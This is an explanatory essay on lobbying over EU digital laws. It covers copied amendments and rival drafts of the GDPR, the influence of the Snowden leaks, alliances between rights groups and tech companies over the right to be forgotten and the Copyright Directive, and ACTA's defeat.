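LobbyPlag first counted 64 passages that matched lobby papers, according to The Daily Dot. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy*, counted 19 members who had tabled text copied from industry. Nine of them belonged to the European Internet Foundation, a forum for members of Parliament that technology companies help to fund. Harbour had tabled the most copied amendments, with 14. Open Rights Group put that at just over a quarter of his amendments, which implies that he had tabled about 55. Harbour told Hastings (2013),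 in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, that he had consulted widely and chosen the amendments he thought would most improve the draft. Marco Maas of LobbyPlag said that a German member had no idea where his wording had come from when the team asked him.

Members copied from rights groups too. Wittich's *Es ist cool, die EU zu trollen* (2013), an interview with the LobbyPlag programmer Sebastian Vollnhals, names Amelia Andersdotter of the Swedish Pirate Party as the member with the most lobby contacts, all of them civil rights organisations. Andersdotter, her party colleague Christian Engström and the Green member Eva Lichtenberger copied extensively from EDRi and from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Hildén's table of the lobbyists whose text was copied also links Bits of Freedom to amendments by social democrats and members of the centre-right European People's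 Party. With few exceptions, though, members on the left copied from rights groups and members on the right from companies.

Lichtenberger did not accept that the two were equivalent, because members received hundreds of submissions from industry and far fewer from NGOs. Vollnhals doubted that the rights groups had gained any influence this way, because as far as the team knew, no committee had adopted any of the amendments by Andersdotter, Engström and Lichtenberger. He also acknowledged that LobbyPlag had only papers in German and English, and that the team could not know how many others existed. We can safely conclude that both sides supplied ready-made text and that members used it, but we cannot tell from the number of matches which side supplied more.

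### Counting and rating the amendments

The civil liberties committee led Parliament's work on the law, and in March 2013 it published 3,133 amendments, which ran to 1,347 pages. For its second project, LobbyPlag rated each amendment by its effect on privacy.

| LobbyPlag's rating | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens privacy | 1,263 | 40% |
| Neutral | 953 | 30% |
| Strengthens privacy | 943 | 30% |

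These add up to 3,159, which is 26 more than the committee's own total, but the difference is too small to affect the shares. The figure of nearly 4,000 amendments is for the whole Parliament. *What drives the European Parliament?* (Moulonguet, 2016) gives it as 3,998, which leaves 865 for the four committees that advised the lead committee. Their members must have tabled more than that, because rapporteur Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, spoke of 300 to 400 from each committee (Agence Europe, *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced*, 2013), and Open Rights Group's brief cites an amendment numbered 872 from the industry committee alone. The 3,998 probably includes only the changes that these four committees voted to recommend.

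The two LobbyPlag projects do not show that lobbyists wrote the 1,263 weakening amendments. Agence Europe's *Industry scores data protection points at EP* noted that Schrems made his first comparison before the lead committee had published its amendments, so the early copying scandal and the ratings concern different sets of texts. A member can also want weaker rules without being lobbied. Privacy campaigners did the rating, which gives a one-word change the same weight as the deletion of an article, but it is still a useful measure of where members stood in the spring of 2013. The Greens, the social democrats and the left mostly proposed stronger rules, while the centre-right, the liberals and the conservatives mostly proposed weaker ones. Futurezone's *Lobbyplag shows* reported that British, Spanish and Irish members leaned towards weakening the law and Austrian, German and French members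 towards strengthening it.

### What reached Parliament's position

Albrecht and the shadow rapporteurs merged this material into a single text with 207 changes to the Commission's proposal. The lead committee adopted it in October 2013 by 51 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 12 March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions.

Hildén found few long passages copied from lobby papers in Parliament's amendments to the GDPR. Hildén used Wcopyfind, a plagiarism detection program, to look for phrases of at least six words that the amendments shared with leaked lobby papers, allowing small differences. EDRi's paper matched most closely, at 16%. AmCham EU's paper matched at 12%, but many of those matches were phrases that both documents had taken from the Commission's proposal, and Hildén saw only one passage that looked like real copying when reading the two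 side by side. Hildén therefore gives the percentages little weight.

The test misses two important kinds of change. It can't detect changes shorter than six words, such as "shall" to "should", or deletions, because Hildén's document contained only what Parliament had added. For example, the Commission had proposed that consent should not count where there is a "significant imbalance" between a person and a company. Amazon and eBay wanted that sentence removed, and members in three committees tabled identical amendments to remove or weaken it. Parliament's position left it out. The Council also took it out of the articles and mentioned the idea only in a recital, as the final law does. Industry got nearly all it wanted here, but a search for copied text would not detect this.

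Parliament's position still strengthened the proposal overall. It raised the maximum fine from 2% of turnover to 5%, required companies to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give, and obliged them to explain the logic behind automated decisions.

### Six ideas in four versions

Hildén therefore tracked ideas as well as wording. The table lists the main results and the organisations that asked for each idea early on.

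| Idea | Who asked for it | Commission 2012 | Parliament 2014 | Council 2015 | Final law 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules for pseudonymous data | Business Software Alliance, AmCham EU, Yahoo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Risk-based approach | AmCham EU, European Privacy Officers Forum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" instead of "explicit" consent | Microsoft, AmCham EU, market researchers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
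| Privacy by default | Article 29 Working Party, BEUC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee codetermination | European trade union federations | No | Yes | No | No, but national law may allow it |
| "Reasonable expectations" test for reusing data | Microsoft | No | Yes | No | In a recital |

The amendments on pseudonymous data had the most copied wording, but they still failed. The lead committee's 2012 draft already contained the idea, on the grounds that it would help research. Parliament's final position presumed that profiling based on such data does not significantly affect people, which would have exempted it from the strictest rules. Hildén points out that this could have covered a lot. Google's advertising ID, for example, is a code rather than a name, but it can reveal more about a phone's owner than a social security number does. The Council did not want a separate category, and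 the final law treats pseudonymous data as personal data. The current proposal to amend the GDPR has reopened, among other questions, how much a company's duties should be reduced when it uses codes instead of names.

Conversely, the risk-based approach was absent from Parliament's position but ended up in the law. Under this approach, a company's duties depend on how much harm its use of data could cause. The Commission's proposal included some of this, requiring an impact assessment only where the processing carried specific risks. AmCham EU and the European Privacy Officers Forum wanted the principle to go much further. In the Council's text, impact assessments, breach reports and prior consultation with the authority all depended on "high risk", and the company made the first assessment of the risk. Under the final law, a company does not have to report a breach to the authority if the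 breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

Hildén calls this the most visible sign of lobbyists' influence on the GDPR. The evidence that industry got what it wanted is strong, because it asked for the principle in writing, the Commission and Parliament did not adopt it in this form, and the Council did. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the Council's choice. Rossi (2018) reports in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* that several governments had told the Council by February 2013 that they found the proposed duties too prescriptive, and governments that wanted less paperwork could have arrived at thresholds without AmCham EU's help. Either way, the Commission later built the AI Act around risk, a principle that business had championed in the GDPR as a way to lighten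 duties.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach to the authority does match a rights group's request. The Commission had proposed 24 hours. EDRi suggested 72 because it worried that too many notices would produce "breach fatigue", while the companies in Hildén's sample wanted no fixed deadline.

On consent, industry was defending existing law. The 1995 directive required "unambiguous" consent, which companies had read so broadly that simply continuing to use a service could count. The Commission chose "explicit" to stop that. The World Federation of Advertisers wanted to require explicit consent only for sensitive data, and the Council agreed. Like the tyre makers, the advertisers could have scored at most zero on Dür and colleagues' scale. They did worse, because under the final law consent requires a "clear affirmative action" and silence does not count.

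Privacy by default is the clearest success for the privacy side. It survived all four versions despite criticism from Microsoft, AmCham EU and the advertisers, although the Council weakened it. Hildén thinks the Working Party and BEUC plausibly persuaded the Commission, because the Commission's first policy paper, in 2010, had not mentioned the principle. But a note to Hildén's table says that the paper did mention it. If the note is right, Commission officials may have had the idea before the advocates asked for it.

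An idea's success depends heavily on which institution takes it up, as employee codetermination shows. Trade unions wanted collective agreements to help govern how employers use workers' data. Parliament agreed and also proposed a ban on surveillance in places such as bathrooms. The Council weakened the whole article on employment, and the final law leaves the matter largely to national rules.

Industry won some of its requests in Parliament, before the Council took its position. One was to let companies process data without consent in the "legitimate interest" of a third party, not just their own. The industry, internal market and legal affairs committees all voted for versions of this, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Data Protection*. Parliament and the Council both included it in their positions, so the trilogue had little to settle on this point. The 1995 directive had contained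 a similar rule, which the Commission had tried and failed to remove.

### Why the Council's wording usually prevailed

Hildén compared the versions and judged that where Parliament and the Council proposed different changes to the same provision, the final law mostly used the Council's. He suggests this is because national justice ministries know more about the subject than members of Parliament, who depend on lobbyists for information. The bargaining also changed a phrase in the limits on how much data a company may collect.

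| Version | Personal data must be ... |
|---|---|
| 1995 directive | "adequate, relevant and not excessive" |
| Commission 2012 | "adequate, relevant, and limited to the minimum necessary" |
| Parliament 2014 | the Commission's words |
| Council 2015 | "adequate, relevant, and not excessive" |
| Final law 2016 | "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" |

The final wording is weaker than the Commission's but stronger than the old rule. The European Banking Federation and the lenders' association Eurofinas had asked for "not excessive", and Harbour had tabled it. The Council could have taken the phrase from them or from the 1995 directive, and text matching cannot show which.

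Fines are the main exception to the Council's success. The Council kept the principle of fines but proposed weaker penalties than the Commission had. The final maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, double the Commission's figure and close to Parliament's 5%.

The right of privacy organisations to complain followed the usual pattern. The Commission wanted them to be able to lodge complaints themselves, and Parliament kept this even though the banks had asked its members to delete it. The Council required a mandate from an individual unless national law allowed complaints without one, and its version became law. This was still enough for some complaints. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, Schrems's organisation NOYB and other groups filed complaints with four national authorities, and the French authority later fined Google €50 million.

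The Council's negotiations are harder to see. LobbyPlag obtained some 11,000 pages of its classified documents and rated the governments' proposals as it had rated the members'. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland in top three EU countries for undermining data privacy*, LobbyPlag counted a proposal as lowering privacy if, for instance, it gave companies exceptions or used unclear wording. Most governments wanted to limit privacy rights. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, and Facebook's chief operating officer congratulated its prime minister on the country's position in the talks.

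Bits of Freedom used freedom of information requests to collect the letters that lobbyists had sent to the Dutch government. Nearly all came from organisations that wanted weaker rules, and the employers' federation VNO-NCW was the most active. The letters resembled the government's position in many places. The group's researcher conceded that the resemblance proves little, since officials might have made up their minds before the letters arrived. Brussels-based NGOs were at a disadvantage in lobbying national governments because few had a strong presence in every capital.

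The results for business were also mixed. Large technology companies wanted one set of rules for the whole EU, but the Council added many national exceptions; EDRi counted 48 in the Council's draft. Publishers and direct marketing companies, which mostly work within one country, gained the most. Atikcan and Chalmers found in *Choosing lobbying sides* that finance and retail firms had stronger reasons than most to oppose the law.

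Hildén concludes that businesses did not "lose", contrary to what Dür and colleagues would say. Much of this dispute depends on the choice of baseline. Rights groups gained large fines, privacy by default and the right to move one's data to another service relative to the 1995 directive, but they lost ground on most of what they had asked for relative to the Commission's proposal. The main gains Hildén credits to privacy advocates were already in the Commission's proposal, which suggests that rights groups got more from the early consultations than from their amendments.

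### How much Edward Snowden changed

On 6 June 2013 Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, said that she would accept nothing below the protection offered by the 1995 directive. This was a defensive position, since the GDPR was meant to raise that protection. A week earlier, Albrecht had complained that members were only watering down existing law. Then newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that described how the agency collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies.

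Rossi argues that the leaks reversed Parliament's direction. He counted articles on internet privacy or the GDPR in leading newspapers of the five largest EU countries between January 2012 and March 2014, and found that the leaks tripled the coverage. His theory, taken from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, is that business loses power as public attention rises. When few people are watching, politicians rely on the expertise of business, and business gets its way. Some of the members' behaviour fits this theory. Centre-right members, whose group had mostly proposed weaker rules, now called for a clause against NSA surveillance. Albrecht said he was surprised that the lead committee took only two hours to agree on his stricter amendments.

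The newspaper count shows that the issue became more prominent, which nobody doubts, but the search terms also caught articles about spying that had little to do with the GDPR. The claim that headlines influenced votes rests on Rossi's account and on statements from participants, who often had an interest in telling the story that way.

*The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) offers a more specific mechanism. Large foreign firms normally have money, expertise and contacts, but when an issue becomes prominent, EU institutions worry about their own legitimacy. The strongest firms then weakened their own coalition, because civil society groups could point to Google and Facebook among the GDPR's opponents to discredit the whole business side, including European companies with ordinary complaints. In Hildén's summary of the argument, activists and privacy-minded members used the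 scandal to press for stricter amendments, but the leaks did not directly change members' minds. This helps explain why DIGITALEUROPE's director complained that Reding was confusing matters by linking the leaks to her law.

Laurer and Seidl tested whether the public debate itself changed. Hildén reports that they studied 103 organisations and politicians using discourse network analysis, which links those that take the same positions in public. The camp supporting the GDPR was smaller and more loosely connected than the camp against it before June 2013, but larger and denser afterwards. This is better evidence of a turning point than a count of articles because it measures who agreed with whom, though it covers public statements and not what the negotiators wrote.

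Moulonguet tested six rival explanations for Parliament's position by interviewing members, assistants, officials and lobbyists, and found the lead committee and the rapporteur especially important. A shadow rapporteur's assistant said that, with another committee in charge, Parliament would have ended up with "very little rules on protection". Both were chosen well before the leaks, and some political groups had forced a vote over giving such an important law to a small party. In March 2013, Albrecht had predicted that the civil liberties committee would hold a more balanced line than the committees advising it.

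The timetable is still a reason to take the leaks seriously. The lead committee first planned to vote in April 2013, then on 29 and 30 May. If it had kept to the second date, it would have voted about a week before the first story, when 40% of the proposed amendments would have weakened the rules. Albrecht might still have held a majority together, but it is hard to imagine him winning by 51 votes to 1. The committee and the rapporteur probably explain why Parliament had a strong text ready, and the leaks probably explain why almost nobody wanted to vote against it.

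The Snowden leaks do not explain the Council's position of June 2015, which came two years after them and was weaker than the Commission's proposal on consent, breach reports and the rights of privacy organisations. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had publicly supported the GDPR after the leaks, yet LobbyPlag rated most of Germany's proposals in the Council as weakening it. The clear effects of the leaks were mainly on the rules about sending data abroad. Parliament and the Council both tightened the conditions for judging whether a foreign country protects data adequately, and Parliament's anti-surveillance clause became Article 48, under which a foreign court's order to hand over data must generally be based on an international agreement. Parliament had also wanted companies to tell people whether their data had been given to public authorities in the past 12 months, but the final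 law does not require this.

In October 2015, during the trilogues, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States. Schrems had brought the case. Hildén thinks the ruling changed little in the GDPR, because both drafts had already tightened the relevant article.

Two things could explain why public anger moved Parliament but not the governments. The Council finished its text later, when the scandal had faded, and it did most of its work in meetings that voters could not follow. The GDPR case alone cannot show how much each mattered, because the Council differed from Parliament in both ways.

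## When rights groups and companies lobbied on the same side

Most fights over the GDPR set companies against privacy campaigners, but some campaigners and some of the largest technology companies asked for nearly the same changes to one of its best-known articles. They did so again a few years later over a copyright law. Political scientists call such allies "strange bedfellows". The rights group gains an ally with more money, staff and contacts, while the company gains one that politicians are less likely to suspect of protecting company profits.

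### Whether unlikely allies win more often

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions that had worked on 50 national political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The members of these coalitions cooperated, whereas Klüver's coalitions could include groups that did not. Junk asked whether coalitions got more of what they wanted when their members represented different kinds of interest, as a software company, a trade union and a consumer association would.

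More diverse coalitions did significantly better than less diverse ones on issues that many lobbyists were working on, but worse on issues that few lobbyists cared about. Junk calls this level of attention among lobbyists "advocacy salience". An issue can have high advocacy salience without appearing in the news.

Junk gives two reasons for the pattern. The first is that politicians facing many lobbyists worry about a backlash if they choose an outcome with narrow support, and a mixed coalition suggests that support is broad. An earlier conference paper, Junk's *Signal Rockets in a Crowd*, compares this to a shortcut, because an official who can't weigh fifty position papers can still notice that business and charities agree. The second is that pressure from rivals makes the coalition's members work together better. When nobody else is lobbying, the signal is worth little, and the members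 still have to meet, compromise and explain themselves to their own supporters.

Junk studied national issues, so the finding may not hold in Brussels. The correlation also can't show that diversity caused the success. Unlikely allies are hard to bring together, so they may form a coalition mainly when they already have a strong case. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a review of 80 articles by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, found that groups' decisions to join a coalition depended mostly on shared ideology and the issue's salience. If salience affects which coalitions form, comparing salient issues with obscure ones also means comparing coalitions that formed for different reasons.

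US evidence also links diversity to influence, but it shows the opposite pattern for salience. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, collected the comments that organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation. Bipartisan and business-dominated coalitions had no such advantage. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger, when they were richer and when salience was low.

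The two studies can both be right. Dwidar's finding on salience is about coalitions in general, while Junk's is about the extra benefit of diversity. Dwidar also studied agency officials, who want workable text when drafting a technical rule and have no voters to please, whereas Junk's argument relies on politicians who fear repercussions. The EU makes both kinds of decision, but the laws in this section were political, so on Junk's evidence a mixed alliance should have helped.

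### Why many companies supported the GDPR

Rights groups can ally with companies only when companies disagree with each other, which is common. *Affluence congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (2023) notes that business groups and public interest organisations often lobby for the same cause, and that companies take different sides depending on what a rule would cost or earn them.

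Atikcan and Chalmers found the same in a dataset of lobbying on the GDPR. A group's main economic sector mattered most to which side it took. Finance and retail firms faced unusual costs and had reason to lobby against the law, but a large and mixed set of firms on the other side had what Atikcan and Chalmers call "superior lobbying firepower". Their earlier paper, *The Business of Internet Privacy*, also reports that American groups of all kinds had reason to oppose the law, as did financial firms from any country, but that IT firms as a sector did not.

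The earlier paper suggests two reasons why a company would accept a strict law. The first is that the company already follows similar rules. A German firm that had complied with strict national law for years would have had less to change than a competitor in a country with looser rules, and the GDPR would bind that competitor too. The second is that compliance costs less in some sectors. Banks and shops hold detailed records of millions of customers and have many uses for them, which probably explains why they expected to pay more than, say, a manufacturer that sells to other companies.

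This finding is probably consistent with the hundreds of amendments that companies wrote to weaken the GDPR, because a company could support the law but oppose some of its clauses. A cloud company, for example, could want one European law instead of 28 national ones and still ask for a weaker definition of consent. Supportive companies made it harder for opponents to defeat the proposal but gave rights groups little help with the wording, except on the right to be forgotten, where some rights groups also wanted weaker wording.

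### The right to be forgotten

The 1995 directive already let people have data erased if a company was processing it unlawfully. Reding, the justice commissioner, wanted a stronger and more recognisable right for the internet age. A representative of internet providers recalled her insisting, before any draft appeared, that the new law would contain a right to be forgotten. Public opinion favoured her. In one EU survey, 67% of people worried about having no control over what they disclosed online, and 15% felt in complete control.

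Copies were the hard part, because a website can delete a photo from its own server but other sites may have copied it or linked to it. Nearly all the lobbying was about Article 17(2) of the GDPR, which covers the duties of the company that first published the data.

Christou and Rashid (2021) reconstructed that lobbying in *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union*, using responses to the Commission's two consultations, position papers, and 15 interviews from 2016 and 2017. They found that rights groups and consumer organisations did not form one camp.

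- BEUC and the German anti-surveillance alliance Freedom Not Fear sided with Reding and wanted the strongest duties on companies.
- EDRi and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation in Washington, accepted the principle but opposed the proposed wording. They feared that websites and search engines would remove lawful speech to avoid trouble.
- eBay, Facebook, the internet providers' association EuroISPA and AmCham EU wanted narrower duties because of the cost and the legal risk.

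The arguments of EDRi, CDT and the companies overlapped a good deal. CDT wrote that a company could hardly identify every third party that held a copy, and that the sites receiving the notices would have to weigh one person's privacy against another's free expression, which they were not competent to do. EDRi objected to private companies, mostly American ones, deciding what to block or remove. Facebook also made a privacy argument, telling members of Parliament that to meet the duty it would in practice have to monitor people's activities across the internet. AmCham EU made a more plainly commercial request, that only a company that had "effectively and knowingly transferred" data to others should have to contact them.

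The rows below show the main versions of the paragraph. *EU Proposals on the Right to be Forgotten* (2013), a workshop paper from Cambridge's Centre for European Legal Studies (CELS), gives the Commission's wording and Albrecht's first draft. EDRi's *COMP Article 17* (2013) gives the committee's version, and the last row comes from the GDPR's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

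| Version | Duty of a company that has published the data |
|---|---|
| Commission's internal draft | Ensure that the data are erased |
| Commission's proposal, January 2012 | Take "all reasonable steps" to inform third parties that the person wants links and copies erased |
| Albrecht's draft, January 2013 | Take "all necessary steps" to have the data erased, but only if it had no legal basis for publishing them |
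| Committee's compromise, October 2013 | Take "all reasonable steps" to have the data erased, including by third parties, but only if it had no legal basis for publishing them |
| Final law, 2016 | Take "reasonable steps", considering technology and cost, to inform others processing the data |

Suppose a website publishes a woman's photo with her consent, a second site copies it, and she then withdraws her consent. Under every version, the first website must delete its own copy. Under the internal draft, it would also have had to get the second site's copy removed. Under Parliament's version, it would have had no further duty, because it had published the photo lawfully. She could still have approached the second site herself. Under the final law, the first website must make a reasonable effort to tell the second site that she wants the photo removed.

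Parliament's text was stricter than the final law for unlawful publication and more lenient for everything else. Albrecht wrote in a note to the draft that a right to be forgotten was "neither realistic nor legitimate" where a publication had a legal basis. The legal scholar David Lindsay, whom Christou and Rashid cite, thought that this turned the article into a strengthened right to erasure, which EDRi and the companies had both argued for. The October version also excused companies whose older storage technology did not allow erasure, a concession to industry alone.

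Christou and Rashid conclude that the companies and the free-expression groups were relatively successful, while BEUC and others who wanted the strongest duties did not get them. They say this agrees with Junk's finding that diverse coalitions do better on salient issues. The comparison is loose, because Junk studied coalitions that worked together, whereas Christou and Rashid call this one "unintended". They also say that they measured success, not influence.

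It is hard to credit the alliance with the largest change, because Commission officials made it before they published the proposal. They replaced a duty to erase copies with a duty to inform others of the erasure request. EDRi and CDT had objected in the 2011 consultation, but Christou and Rashid attribute the change mostly to heavy lobbying by industry and the US government. In exchange for the weaker duty, Reding kept the name "right to be forgotten". The maximum fine for breaching this article also fell to 1% of worldwide turnover, half of the highest rate in the proposal.

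The governments' own preferences are enough to explain the last change, from Parliament's duty to erase back to a duty to inform, and few governments needed a rights group to persuade them. Germany, Spain, Denmark and the UK were sceptical of anything beyond a person's right to have a company delete its own copy of their data. Austria, Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Sweden worried about European companies' competitiveness. Only France pushed to strengthen the right explicitly for minors.

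The alliance probably influenced Albrecht. He favoured strong privacy rights, and interviewees described him as willing to listen to civil society. The free-expression argument gave him a principled reason to limit a privacy right, whereas eBay's complaint that the right was expensive would have given him little reason to do so. He accepted that the Commission's text could have left private companies policing the internet.

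Even so, the free-expression groups did less well than the companies. Negotiators adopted the change both had wanted, a lighter duty to chase copies, but left out the groups' other request, procedural checks on invalid requests, which would have protected people who post content rather than the companies that host it. In *The Final Draft of Europe's "Right to Be Forgotten" Law* (2015), Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who had previously worked for Google, wrote that the agreed text still strongly encouraged websites to delete challenged content even if the request had no legal basis. She thought simple checks would have fixed this without weakening anyone's privacy. In a later article, *The new, worse 'right to be forgotten'*, she called the provision bad news for free expression but thought regulators could still interpret it well. The groups did get an exception for "freedom of expression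 and information", but the Commission's proposal had already contained most of it.

In May 2014, in the middle of the negotiations, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Spanish man's case against Google that the 1995 directive already let people ask search engines to remove certain results for searches on their names. Before the ruling, search engines would have had no such clear duty if the negotiations had failed. Afterwards, they had that duty whatever Parliament and the Council did. The ruling changed how search engines handled removals more than the wording of Article 17 did.

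The alliance broke up over penalties. Most rights groups wanted meaningful fines and the companies did not, and the final law made breaches of Article 17 subject to the GDPR's highest maximum fine. The law also covers companies based elsewhere that handle the data of people in the EU. Christou and Rashid treat this as a concession industry made in exchange for a narrower article.

### The Copyright Directive

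The alliance over copyright was far more visible, and it lost the main vote. Under EU rules from 2000, a website that hosted other people's uploads was not liable for a pirated song or film unless it knew about the copy and failed to remove it. Record companies complained that this let YouTube pay too little for music, because it could always offer to take the music down instead. In September 2016 the Commission proposed a copyright directive whose Article 13 required large hosting sites to cooperate with rightsholders and take measures, "such as the use of effective content recognition technologies", to keep protected works off their services. Article 13 became Article 17 in the adopted directive and is unrelated to Article 17 of the GDPR.

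EDRi, Wikimedia, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and many other rights groups opposed Article 13 because a filter can recognise a song but can't tell whether the clip is a parody, a review or piracy. In an open letter in October 2017, more than 50 organisations, most of them working on human rights and press freedom, asked for the article to be deleted. Technology companies and their associations, including CCIA Europe, opposed it because of the legal risk and the cost of licences. Some of the cooperation was organised through Copyright for Creativity, a Brussels coalition of libraries, digital rights groups and technology businesses.

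Both sides of the alliance wanted the article gone, but they would have ranked the alternatives differently. YouTube mainly feared direct liability for what users upload. It had run a filter called Content ID since 2007, so a duty to filter would have cost it little and might have burdened smaller rivals. The rights groups mainly objected to compulsory filtering and were not concerned with YouTube's licence fees. A compromise that removed direct liability but required filtering, or the reverse, would have divided them.

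In June 2018 Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 14 to 9 to adopt a text by its rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. Normally the committee could then have started trilogues, but under Parliament's rules a tenth of its members could demand a vote of the full Parliament first. Opponents forced that vote in July and defeated the text. Parliament adopted Voss's amended version in September.

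| Date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2018 | Start trilogues with the committee's text | 278 | 318 |
| 12 September 2018 | Adopt the amended negotiating position | 438 | 226 |
| 26 March 2019 | Allow votes on individual amendments to the final deal | 312 | 317 |
| 26 March 2019 | Adopt the final deal | 348 | 274 |

The July vote was the campaign's greatest success. It forced Voss to rewrite the text, though not to delete Article 13. His new version exempted small companies, non-profit encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, and sites where programmers share open-source code. Opponents could therefore no longer cite several sympathetic examples of who the article would harm. Wikimedia kept campaigning anyway, and German Wikipedia shut itself down for a day the following March.

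The trilogues nearly failed in January 2019, when eleven governments rejected the Council Presidency's draft. Germany wanted to exempt small companies with a turnover below €20 million a year, while France wanted hardly any exemption. They settled on a narrow exemption, and the negotiators announced a deal on 13 February.

| Subject | Parliament's position, September 2018 | Final directive, 2019 |
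|---|---|---|
| Liability | Platforms are responsible for what users upload and must seek licences | The same, but a platform escapes liability if it made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified, and removes works when notified |
| Small companies | Exempt | Lighter duties for services less than three years old with a turnover under €10 million |
| Filters | Automated blocking should be avoided | No such sentence, but no general duty to monitor uploads |
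| Lawful uses | Platforms must take special account of copyright exceptions | Cooperation with rightsholders must not block lawful uploads, and every country must protect quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche |
| Complaints | Human review and access to an independent body | Human review and an out-of-court procedure |

The "best efforts" rule mostly helped the platforms. It eased their main worry, liability, by giving them a way to avoid it that Parliament had not offered. In the weeks before the deal, rightsholders including record companies, broadcasters and sports leagues asked the negotiators to stop because they thought current law served them better. The rule did not ease the rights groups' main worry, because a platform that receives millions of uploads can hardly show best efforts to keep out listed works without a filter.

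Opponents of the deal made a last attempt on 26 March, asking Parliament to allow votes on individual amendments so that members could delete the article and approve the rest. They lost by five votes. Several members said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button. Their corrections would have reversed the result, but Parliament does not rerun votes for that reason. Even if the request had passed, it is uncertain whether a majority would have deleted the article, since not all members who wanted to vote on it opposed it.

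#### The charge that the protest served Google

Supporters of the directive spent much of the campaign arguing that its opponents were working for Google, and they had some evidence. In October 2018 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, urged the site's creators to speak out against Article 13, and YouTube promoted the campaign to its users. Google stood to save money if the article was dropped. In February 2019 the Commission published a blog post saying that "the mob was told to save the dragon and slay the knight", with the platforms as the dragon. It withdrew the post within days. Daniel Caspary, who led the German Christian Democrats in Parliament, claimed that an NGO was paying demonstrators. EDRi had offered to cover travel costs for a small number of activists who wanted to talk to their members of Parliament.

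The strong version of the charge, that Google invented the rights groups' objections, is wrong. Rights groups had attacked Article 13 since 2016, two years before YouTube addressed its users. David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and internet pioneers including Tim Berners-Lee criticised it in June 2018. About five million people signed a petition against it, and tens of thousands marched in Germany on 23 March 2019. The weaker charge, that YouTube's campaign made the protest louder, is harder to dismiss, and no one can say how many of the emails that members received would have arrived without it.

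Fair or not, the charge hurt the protest by giving members a reason to discount it. The charge also reversed the tactic that Kalyanpur and Newman described in the GDPR debate, since publishers and record labels now used Google to discredit civil society.

Junk's result suggests that a diverse alliance should do well on such a prominent issue, but this one did not stop the article. One reason is that the other side was diverse too. Authors, journalists and musicians joined publishers, film producers and record labels in supporting the article, and Paul McCartney wrote to members of Parliament before the July vote. A mixed coalition signals broad support only if the other side isn't mixed as well. The article's opponents were also defending the existing rules against a Commission that wanted change, and in Dür and colleagues' data that side generally lost.

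#### What the safeguards were worth

The safeguards for users, which looked like minor concessions in 2019, turned out to matter. Under the EU's earlier copyright law, governments could choose whether to allow parody or quotation, but they must now allow both for uploads to platforms. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the filtering obligations, and in April 2022 the Court refused because of the safeguards. It reasoned that platforms need only make their best efforts to keep protected works out, but must ensure that lawful uploads aren't blocked. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is therefore incompatible with the directive.

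Germany went further when it wrote the directive into national law in 2021. Platforms there must generally leave short excerpts online while a complaint is being decided, for example up to 15 seconds of music or film that a user has combined with other material. The largest demonstrations were in German cities, and when the German government later voted for the directive, it promised to avoid filters as far as possible. The protests probably had more effect on this law than on the trilogue, which had ended five weeks before the marches.

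### ACTA and the advantage of a simple no

Seven years earlier, protesters had defeated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty meant to set common standards for enforcing copyright and trademarks. The EU negotiated it with the United States, Japan and others, largely in secret, and signed it in January 2012. Critics feared that it would push internet providers to police their customers. Demonstrations began in Poland and spread across Europe in February, and a petition collected more than two million signatures. On 4 July 2012 Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

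Parliament must consent to such a treaty before the EU can join it, but can't amend it. The protesters therefore needed only a majority for "no". They did not have to agree on better wording, and negotiators could not trade away their demand in a trilogue. Members also gave up little by refusing, because the Commission had insisted all along that ACTA would not require any change to EU law. The copyright vote of March 2019 also became a yes-or-no vote once Parliament had declined to consider amendments, but a "no" would have rejected a whole directive, including rules for researchers, museums and press publishers that many members wanted.

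Andreas Dür told the Austrian research magazine scilog that such groups are willing to use emotional arguments and launch public campaigns, citing ACTA as an example. In a 2014 article, he and Gemma Mateo argued that these groups had "derailed" the treaty by changing public opinion. That is a stronger claim than saying the groups got the outcome they wanted, and ACTA supports it better than most cases would. Parliament had been expected to approve the treaty, the law did not change between January and July, and the protests took place in between.

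### What a company ally brings and what it costs

An industry ally can get a rights group into more meetings, though Logeart's results suggest that a few extra meetings would change little. Companies also know how their systems work. When CDT wrote that a website could not trace every copy of a photo, eBay could confirm it from experience, and each made the other more believable. Junk's companion article, *Co-operation as currency*, treats cooperation as a resource that groups can use in place of money. Partners gather information and plan together, and they present one position.

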